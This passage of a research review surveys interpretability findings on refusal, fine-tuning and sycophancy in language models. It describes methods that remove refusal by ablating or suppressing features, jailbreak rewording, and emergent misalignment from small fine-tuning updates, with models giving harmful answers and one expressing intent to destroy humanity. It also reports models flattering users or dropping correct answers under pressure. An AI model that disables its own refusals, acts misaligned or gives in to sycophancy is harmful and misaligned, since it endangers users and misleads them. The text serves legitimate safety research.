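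The choice of direction had more effect on the reasons the model gave. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made the model cite its limitations in every refusal in a sample of 25, even though the requests were harmful. The direction for inappropriate topics made it cite safety or ethics in every refusal. This pattern was weaker in the other two models, which most often cited safety even under the first direction.

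Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The researchers removed one direction derived from safety refusals and measured how many requests in each category the model still refused.

| Requests | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Need an ability the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
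| The seven other categories (range) | 0–15% | 2–43% | 0–17% |

About 30% to 50% of refusals survived ablation in most of the non-safety categories. The Gemma column is the most reliable because the researchers selected requests that Gemma refused before ablation, then reused them for the other models. Llama's 11% for incomplete requests may be low partly because Llama didn't refuse many of them even before ablation.

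These results suggest that the non-safety refusals use something besides the safety direction, but the effect of ablation depended heavily on which prompts were used to compute the direction. On a combined test set, ablating a direction computed from one sample of a safety dataset reversed 2% of Gemma's refusals, while a direction from another sample of the same size from that dataset reversed 76%. The paper also reports that ablating a direction computed from all eleven categories reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, and treats this as evidence of a shared component. However, its appendix lists those figures under other ways of choosing prompts and gives averages of only 46%, 38% and 35% for the eleven-category direction. The evidence for a shared component is therefore weaker than the higher figures suggest.

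### A shared core and a tail

To find the features behind these directions, the researchers compared how often each SAE feature was active just before the model's reply. The score of feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = p_j(\text{refused}) - p_j(\text{answered}),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of prompts on which the feature is active, first among requests the model correctly refused and then among benign ones it answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.8.

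They averaged the directions of the top-scoring features in each category and steered with the average, testing sets of one to fifteen features. Sets of about ten worked best for this kind of steering, because smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones brought in noisy features. This result doesn't show how many features refusal needs.

In Gemma, sets of ten features raised refusal to between 71% and 100%, and over-refusal to between 65% and 100%. Random features had much weaker effects. The Llama results were less consistent. The ten features for crime made the model refuse 98% of benign requests but only 59% of the requests it should refuse, which does not match the usual trade-off.

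The researchers also listed the 1,000 top-scoring features for each category at three layers of Gemma, using a dictionary of 16,384 features per layer. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. The researchers call these a shared core and describe the features found in only one or a few categories as a longer tail. But only about 280 to 350 features appeared in some lists and not others, so the tail is smaller than the core. The core's size depends on the cutoff of 1,000. A list that long may include many features that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones, and nobody ablated the 880 or so shared features to see whether refusal needs them.

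### Searching for small causal sets

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of features that controls refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with features that pointed in nearly the refusal direction, estimated how much each one affected the first word of the reply, and kept the top 20 for each prompt. Setting these features to negative values, a stronger change than ablation, weakened refusal in both models. Reasoning scores fell only slightly, apart from a larger drop for Llama on a school science test. They chose 20 after trying several set sizes, so some of the features may be unnecessary.

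Yeo and colleagues then built a set of features for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features appeared in every set for Gemma and ten in every set for Llama. Changing these common features weakened refusal more than changing the category-specific ones, even within the specific features' own category. In Llama, changing the specific features alone had little effect. They therefore treated the common features as refusal features and the specific ones as harm features, which represent content such as violence or drugs.

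If harm features act upstream of refusal features, suppressing them should reduce the refusal features' activity. Suppressing them cut this activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random feature sets 100 times as large cut it by 5% and 19%. Part of the harm features' influence on refusal therefore seems to pass through the refusal features.

Rewording harmful requests to look innocent gave similar results. When the rewording got an answer, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than on a plainly worded version. When it failed, they were only 18% less active in Gemma and 10% in Llama. In Llama, the harm features changed much less than the refusal features (10% when the rewording worked), so the model may still have represented the harm in requests that it answered.

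Prakash and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, studied the same two models but searched by ablation. They started with a larger pool of features near the refusal direction and discarded those whose removal barely changed how likely the reply was to begin with "I". Across 861 harmful prompts, this left 2,538 different features for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Ablating the features found for each prompt led Gemma to comply with 33% of the prompts and Llama with 70%, while ablating equal numbers of random active features had almost no effect. A later stage added features that seemed to interact with these, bringing the totals to 2,702 for Gemma and 556 for Llama, but ablating the new sets led the models to comply with fewer prompts (31% and 57%).

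These totals are not comparable with the 20 features that Yeo and colleagues used, because each total combines the sets for hundreds of prompts and grows with the number of prompts. The gap between the two models also comes partly from the search, which considered up to 20 times as many candidates per layer in Gemma, so Llama's smaller total is not good evidence that its refusals depend on fewer features.

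### Redundant features

Of the features found by ablation, 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 and 77 of Llama's 110 were inactive on the prompts where they appeared to matter. With the inactive features left out of the ablation, Gemma complied with 103 prompts instead of about 280, and Llama with 372 instead of about 600. Prakash and colleagues concluded that some features stay dormant until ablation removes others and then help to preserve refusal, much like the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. A search that considers only active features would miss them.

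The location of these features in Llama complicates that explanation. After the active features were ablated, 74% of the dormant ones switched on at special formatting tokens, almost always at the marker that opens the text. A transformer processes text from left to right, so activations at that marker cannot depend on the harmful request that follows. The features there were responding to the ablation itself, which may have disturbed the model in a way that had little to do with refusal. Yeo and colleagues excluded the same token from their search because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

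The evidence that dormant features act as backups is somewhat better in Gemma, where they activated on a wider range of tokens. When Gemma was asked about the benefits of meditation, amplifying these features made it call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to answer.

### One feature that opens a refusal

Kazei studied how small models respond to factual questions they cannot answer. Some decline, and others confidently make something up. In Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model than those above, one feature stood out on three measures of its link to refusal. It was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers.

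Kazei added this feature's direction to the stream just before the first word of the reply, on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. For all 30, a high enough strength changed the most likely first word to one that typically opens a refusal. But only about a third of the replies became full refusals. The others began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with that kind of opening, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals. The feature therefore seems to control the opening, while later words determine whether the model declines.

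Other features were also active on refusals, including one linked to apologetic wording that was active on 97% of them. Adding that feature's direction never made the model open with an apology. Of the features tested, only the first had the causal effect. A different direction, found with a linear probe, could also change the opening, even though it was 81 degrees away from the first feature's direction.

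This experiment shows that one of the dictionary's 32,768 features is enough to start a refusal, but not that refusal depends on that feature alone. Kazei did not test whether the same feature controls refusals of harmful requests. The dictionary also explained only 50% of the variance in these activations. Kazei searched all the features for one that marks made-up answers and found none, but such a signal could lie in the half of the variance that the dictionary misses.

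### Why the count depends on the dictionary

Changing the dictionary's size can change the count even if the language model stays the same. A small dictionary might have one feature for harmful requests, while a larger one has separate features for weapons, fraud and hate speech. This is called feature splitting, and here it would raise the count from one to three.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a small language model using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to about 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. A check of the features' directions confirmed that the larger dictionaries were mostly splitting existing features rather than finding new ones.

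Absorption can hide a general feature. Suppose the network represents harm along $h$ and weapons along $w$, and a request about weapons produces $h + w$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct it. A dictionary with one feature along $h$ and another along $h + w$ needs only one, so training for sparsity favors the second dictionary. Its harm feature then stays inactive on requests about weapons, although the network still represents harm there. A researcher who counts active features would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent harm on these requests, and ablating the harm feature would not remove the harm signal from them.

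Retraining the same kind of SAE from a different random starting point can also give different features. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30% of features overlap between such SAEs. Kazei, like Yeo and colleagues, applied dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions. Yeo and colleagues checked that theirs transferred well, but such a dictionary could still lack a feature that appeared only during safety training.

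A feature also doesn't always correspond to a single concept. In the study of eleven categories, a language model labeled one Gemma feature as harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given only requests beyond a model's abilities.

Unexplained variance also affects the count, because when researchers keep the SAE's error during ablation, any part of refusal that the error carries survives, however many features they remove. A set of ten features is therefore evidence that those ten features from that dictionary are enough to produce the reported effect. Another dictionary for the same layer could give a different number.

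### A dictionary for weights

Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method that divides up the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each component maps one input direction, $v_c$, to one output direction, $u_c$, as in a singular value decomposition. But the directions in a singular value decomposition must be at right angles to each other, so it cannot have more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The new method has no such limit, so it can separate computations that share dimensions.

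For each token, a second network estimates how much the model's output depends on each component, from 0 (not at all) to 1. Training keeps these estimates low while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unneeded components is partly or fully removed. Some of these combinations are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

This requirement discourages splitting one component into several. Suppose the method replaced a component with ten near-copies and marked only one as needed for a given token. The output would have to stay correct whichever of the other nine were removed, including when none were. But with all ten in place, the combined output would be about ten times too large, so training would penalize the split.

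The team decomposed the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were active, and the model used an average of 205 for each token. In a separate test, they varied the number of available components from half to four times the number in the main run. The number of active components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly different definition of active. This count was much less sensitive to the dictionary's size than the transcoder counts were.

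This dictionary is incomplete too. Keeping only the components with a nonzero estimate for each token raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The output broke down completely under a longer search for damaging combinations.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the components to study behaviors such as choosing a gendered pronoun and closing a bracket. They have not applied the method to refusal, to any other safety behavior, or to a model with safety training. A chat model with 8 billion weights, like the Llama models above, is about 120 times as large as the model they decomposed.

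## How small a weight update can install a safety behavior or a misaligned one?

Most of the counts so far come from removing parts of a finished model. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to measure how few numbers training must adjust to give a model a behavior it lacks. They have found that a rank-1 update can be enough to install either refusal or misalignment.

### Training in a random subspace

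Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained small networks that could move in only a few directions. For a network with $D$ weights, they froze the starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random $D \times d$ matrix $P$, and trained only the $d$ numbers in $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Every weight can still change, but not independently of the others. Li and colleagues raised $d$ until the network reached 90% of the performance of normal training, and called that value of $d$ the intrinsic dimension.

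In their toy example, a vector of 1,000 weights is divided into ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten equations leave 990 dimensions in which the weights can vary freely. A random subspace with ten dimensions almost surely contains a solution, but one with nine almost surely does not, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

For a handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights, the intrinsic dimension was about 750, or 0.4% of the weights. Across 20 versions of this network, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the intrinsic dimension depended much more on the task than on the network's size. It also depended on the threshold. When Li and colleagues required the network to match normal training, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to $D$.

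Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to pretrained language models. They trained only 200 numbers in RoBERTa, an early language model, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

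Training in a random subspace gives only an upper bound on the smallest possible count, because a better-chosen subspace may need fewer dimensions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) also points out that a subspace may contain a good solution that gradient descent fails to find. In its experiments on small networks, training a sparse set of weights chosen using the data often required fewer trainable parameters than training in a random subspace.

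### Counting the parameters in LoRA

For large language models, the usual way to restrict an update is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ maps $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs to $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, then $B$ has $r$ columns of length $d_{\text{out}}$ and $A$ has $r$ rows of length $d_{\text{in}}$. Their product has rank at most $r$, and training adjusts $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is fixed before training.

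In the textbook transformer from the first section, an attention matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 update trains 8,192 numbers for that matrix and 20,480 for an MLP matrix, which has 4,096 dimensions on one side and 16,384 on the other. Updating all four attention matrices and both MLP matrices in each of the 32 layers at rank 1 takes 2.4 million numbers, or 0.04% of the model's 6.4 billion weights. Rank 32 takes 75 million, or 1.2%.

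"Rank 1" therefore doesn't fully describe an update's size, since the update could adapt one matrix or, as in this example, 192. Rank also doesn't limit how much the weights change. The product $BA$ normally changes every entry in the matrix, and training can make those changes large.

### Rank-1 updates that install refusal

Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, and fine-tuning it on refusals afterward tends to lower its reasoning scores. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested whether a smaller update would avoid this loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. To measure safety, they had another model judge the answers to 310 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and a second set from BeaverTails. They tested reasoning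 on AIME 2024 (competition math), GPQA (science), and HumanEval and MBPP (coding).

Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate. Rank-1 updates to the MLP matrices made them about as safe and kept most of their accuracy, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14B model on coding. Raising the rank in the 14B model did not help. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.

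An even smaller update, which adapted only one of the three matrices in each MLP in 16 of the 48 layers, worked as well on AIME and GPQA and slightly less well on coding. Its ranks add up to 16 across the whole model. By contrast, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the weight changes made by full fine-tuning and found a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. An unrestricted update can thus have a far higher rank than the task requires.

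The tests did not include jailbreaks, which the paper treats as a separate problem. The benign tests were math, science and coding problems, so they would not show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

To explain when a low-rank update suffices, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyzed a linear model that has learned an old task and is then fine-tuned on a new one. They call the stable rank of each task's target matrix its intrinsic dimension, which is a different quantity from the count of trained numbers above. Write $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ for these stable ranks, and $C$ for the loss of a model that always outputs zero. After a LoRA update of rank $r$, the loss on the new task satisfies

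$$L_{\text{new}} \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{s_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

A rank-1 update to a task with a stable rank of 4 therefore leaves at least three quarters of the loss. Too high a rank causes a different problem. If the new task requires only rank $r_{\text{new}}$, the surplus can damage the old task by up to

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}},$$

plus a term that becomes negligible under the theorem's assumptions. With a surplus of 6 and an old task of stable rank 60, the limit is a tenth of $C$. The proof assumes that the two tasks use inputs at right angles to each other, which may not be true of refusal and reasoning.

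The theory predicts that LoRA works best when the new task is simple and the old one complex. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They suggest that following instructions is a lower-dimensional ability than reasoning. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and LoRA has worked on larger models that don't reason before answering. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to refuse, using only safety data. The table gives the success rate of jailbreaks from one benchmark, WildJailbreak, and accuracy on MMLU.

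| Model | Measure | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak success | 40.05% | 0.05% | 7.80% |
| | MMLU | 70.43% | 67.22% | 69.47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak success | 18.30% | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| | MMLU | 54.48% | 9.34% | 53.49% |
| Mistral-7B | Jailbreak success | 56.70% | 0.00% | 7.15% |
| | MMLU | 56.81% | 6.25% | 53.36% |

Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused benign instructions too, which partly explains their near-perfect safety. The LoRA updates were larger in magnitude than the full fine-tuning updates in most layers, so LoRA's advantage did not come from changing the weights less. That advantage also depended on the training method. With preference training (DPO), LoRA lowered jailbreak success in the Qwen model only to 29.40%, compared with 15.95% for full fine-tuning.

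Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, report that LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning on safety. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman in support, although that paper found the two about equally safe. They attribute LoRA's worse results to the adapters' random initialization, so they initialized rank-16 adapters from the directions of sparse autoencoder features that differed between safe and unsafe responses. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning, while training 0.19% of the parameters. If they are right, ordinary LoRA fell short because training did not find a good low-rank solution, even though one existed. Failing to install a behavior at a given rank is therefore weak evidence that the behavior needs a higher rank.

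### Matrices that need different numbers of ranks

A single rank for every matrix is convenient, but safety may not be spread evenly among them. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, estimated how many ranks each matrix in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs to hold its safety information. Like Wei and colleagues, they decomposed each matrix's outputs during refusals, then kept enough components to reach a chosen share of the entropy. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them, the first $r$ components contribute

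$$H_r = -\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i \log p_i.$$

At a 90% threshold, the shares of ranks kept in two attention matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30%. Which matrix needed the fewest ranks also changed with depth.

The entropy rule gives weak components more weight than their share of the energy, so this result need not conflict with the finding that rank 1 is enough. With the singular values 10, 2, 1 and 1 from the first section, the first component has 94% of the energy but only 21% of the entropy, because $-p\log p$ is small when $p$ is close to 1. A 90% energy rule would keep one component, while a 90% entropy rule would keep all four. The two attention matrices also differ in size, with 1,024 outputs in one and 4,096 in the other, so 400 ranks would be 39% of full rank for the first and 10% for the second.

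More fundamentally, Zhou and colleagues measured how the outputs vary during refusals, and that variation includes everything the model does to write a sentence. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how much the weights had to change for refusals to appear. The same matrix could need a rank in the hundreds by the first measure and a rank of one by the second.

### Emergent misalignment from one adapter

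Small updates can also make a model misaligned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that were misogynistic and some that expressed an intent to destroy humanity. GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. This is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to broad misaligned behavior.

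Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also introduced training sets of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports, which cause emergent misalignment more strongly than insecure code does. Soligo and colleagues found in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models fine-tuned in different ways acquired similar directions for misalignment, which researchers can add or ablate.

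A replication reproduced the effect of a single rank-1 adapter, but some of the claims around it did not hold up. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model rate the answers. The first phase sharply increased misaligned answers. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and the third phase did not bring it back.

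That apparent cure came largely from the length of the training answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, so it is not a reliable sign of when a model becomes misaligned.

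### Misalignment at ranks 1 to 64

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that higher-rank updates produced less misaligned behavior in Qwen2.5-32B. If the behavior took a lot of capacity to learn, higher-rank updates should produce more of it. They fine-tuned the model on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code at four LoRA ranks, then collected 800 answers at each rank to eight questions unrelated to code. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

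| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Broad misalignment fell at every step, while insecure code, the narrow behavior in the training data, became more common overall, though not steadily. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave a misalignment rate of about 0.3%. Models trained at higher ranks answered in code more often, which could have hidden some misalignment, but the misalignment rate also fell among coherent prose answers.

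The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is too large to result from the sampling of answers. Differences between neighboring ranks are less certain, because repeated training runs can differ by a few points. For instance, rank 32 gave 3.4% instead of 5.1% in the paper's main comparison.

The result did not extend to smaller models. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the effect appears abruptly somewhere between 14 and 32 billion weights. They tested only three sizes from one model family, so the evidence for a sharp threshold is weak.

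### Do small updates recruit an existing direction?

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the model already has a direction for a misaligned persona before fine-tuning. A low-rank update has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the persona instead, because this makes such code somewhat more likely. They call this recruitment. A higher-rank update can learn the narrow task directly, without changing the persona.

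The misalignment direction was estimated as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Even in the base model, it separated the two kinds of answers fairly well, scoring 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The LoRA update trained on insecure code lay along this direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for an update trained on secure code. Adding the direction to a different model that had only pretraining in common with the first raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating that model's own misalignment direction lowered misalignment from 21% to 10%.

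The cosine between the direction and the overall change in the model's activations fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. This matches the fall in misalignment, but even at rank 1 the direction accounts for only about 3% of the change's squared length ($0.17^2$). Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, so the negative cosine is not specific to insecure code.

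Other results do not fit an account in which training only moves the model along one direction. Steering toward the persona during training did not produce recruitment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering with random directions did not raise it.

Higher capacity also does not generally prevent emergent misalignment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned in the 32B model and 24% in the 7B model. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to capacity combined with distance in the model's internal representations, where insecure code is the distant case. They reject the simpler explanation that openly harmful training answers cause more misalignment, because the rate did not rise steadily as the harm became more explicit.

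Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found the reverse trend in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Misalignment rose as the LoRA rank increased from 4 to 128, and full fine-tuning on harmful datasets produced misalignment rates of 17% to 37%. They also tracked how fine-tuning moved each model along seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On the harmful datasets tested with both methods, LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the models in nearly the same direction (cosines of at least 0.91). Misalignment also depended heavily on the dataset. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of change, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29%.

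The finding that misalignment falls as rank increases is therefore limited to insecure code in one 32B model. The evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning and affects behavior is stronger than the evidence that a shortage of capacity activates it.

### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

An even smaller update shows why the size of an update is a poor measure of what a behavior uses. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA, which can shrink an update to a single trained number. It changes each matrix by

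$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the strongest components (usually two) of the original matrix, and each $P_i$ is a small random matrix. Training keeps all of these frozen and adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The update therefore mostly rescales and remixes directions that the model already uses.

The size of the smallest update that works depends partly on the training method. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. They suggest that imitation requires a model to learn the wording of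 each solution, whereas a reward conveys little beyond whether the answer was right.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a method for solving math problems, so the model must already have had one. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may only have changed the model's style, for example by making its answers longer. Their results partly support this. In a second evaluation setup, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. But the gains on harder tests were larger. Average accuracy over six math benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

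Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as Aghajanyan and colleagues had found for earlier models. The method was less effective in Llama models, which barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They tested only math, so it is unknown whether training 13 parameters could install refusal.

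The same reasoning applies to refusal and misalignment. Suppose a network uses a million weights to compute how harmful a request is, and refuses if the result exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is so high that the network never refuses, an update can install refusal by lowering that one number. Refusal then depends on all the weights that compute harmfulness, and damaging them could end it. A rank-1 update that makes a model refuse shows that training had little to add, perhaps because the model already had a direction that could control refusal. We would still have to remove parts of the network to find out how much of it the new refusals use.

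## How much of a network does sycophancy use?

Sycophancy includes agreeing with a user's wrong answer, dropping a correct answer when the user challenges it, and flattering the user. In 2026, researchers searched for the components behind these behaviors, mostly with the methods they had used on refusal. The sets they found range from a thousand weights to about 3% of the units in some MLP layers. Few of these numbers measure the smallest set that sycophancy needs.

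### Dropping a correct answer under challenge

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B by asking them questions from TruthfulQA, then expressing doubt about each answer without suggesting another. Its sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to incorrect ones when challenged.

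Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish these reversals from cases where the model kept its answer. The best probes on Gemma's residual stream and MLP activations reached 99.6% and 97.3% accuracy. Only a sparse group of attention heads in the middle layers gave accurate probes. The researchers then used the probes' directions to steer each type of component away from sycophancy. The table gives the sycophancy rates.

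| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, probe directions | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe directions | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe directions | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models and changed accuracy on first answers by less than three points. Probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect, but steering it barely helped Gemma, so probe accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well steering worked.

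The drop in Gemma could be due to chance. The published percentages match a test set of 164 questions. If that was its size, reversals fell from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90. Gemma's accuracy on second answers rose by 11 points, but slightly more than half of that gain came from questions it had first answered wrongly. The Llama result is stronger, although random directions produced about a third of the drop. Genadi and colleagues tuned the number of heads along with the steering strength, so the experiment does not measure how many heads sycophancy needs.

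### Heads that carry the user's opinion

A search for attention heads behind sycophancy can also pick up heads that just produce the answer. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but wrongly when the user endorsed a wrong option. It compares these with versions that contain no opinion but swap the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model's answer letter changes in both cases, but only the first change involves an opinion.

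They copied each head's output from the plain question into the two altered versions and measured how far this restored the original answer:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new one. If $\Delta$ is 4 on the plain question, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, then $\bar\Delta$ is 3/6, so the patch restores half the difference.

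Heads in the later layers had similar effects in both versions, which suggests that they retrieve whichever answer the model gives. A few earlier heads had an effect only when the user stated an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching four of these heads together cut the sycophancy rate on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in the other two models. Patching ten heads cut the rate to 18.6% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B, and patching twenty cut Gemma's rate to 13.1%.

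The same heads carry the user's opinion when the format changes. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads stayed in the top ten when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. Eight also stayed in the top ten when the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. The heads seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred answer more than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, that output promoted the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did.

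When the user expressed doubt but named no answer, only four of the ten heads stayed in the top ten. Several heads that mattered only in this setting encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Mistral also used largely different heads for the two kinds of pressure. Gemma changed its answer too rarely under doubt alone to test. Genadi and colleagues' challenge also expressed doubt without naming an answer, so the heads they found may not be the ones that carry a user's opinion.

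Most of Llama's opinion heads existed before instruction tuning. Seven of the ten strongest were already in the base model's top ten, but the average effect of the ten more than doubled after tuning. The retrieval heads hardly changed.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found heads with the opposite effect. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between prompts with correct and incorrect user opinions, and kept those that also responded strongly to whether an isolated statement was true. In Gemma-2-2B this left 13 of 208 heads. Zeroing them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist a false opinion. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads reflect truthfulness, because the ranking contrasted correct with incorrect opinions.

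Researchers who count heads for sycophancy therefore have to state the direction of the effect. Pandey kept only the top 15 heads for each task, so the count could not have exceeded 15. In models with 70 billion weights, averaging out the corresponding heads no longer reliably changed sycophancy, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

### Why patching and ablation rank heads differently

Chen and colleagues ranked the opinion heads separately by patching and by ablation, and they explain why the two rankings differ. Suppose a head's output after the user states an opinion is $c + o$, where $o$ depends on the opinion and $c$ is present without it. Patching in the head's output from the plain question removes only $o$, while ablation zeroes the head and so removes $c$ as well. If $c$ serves some other function, such as reading the question, ablation damages that function too.

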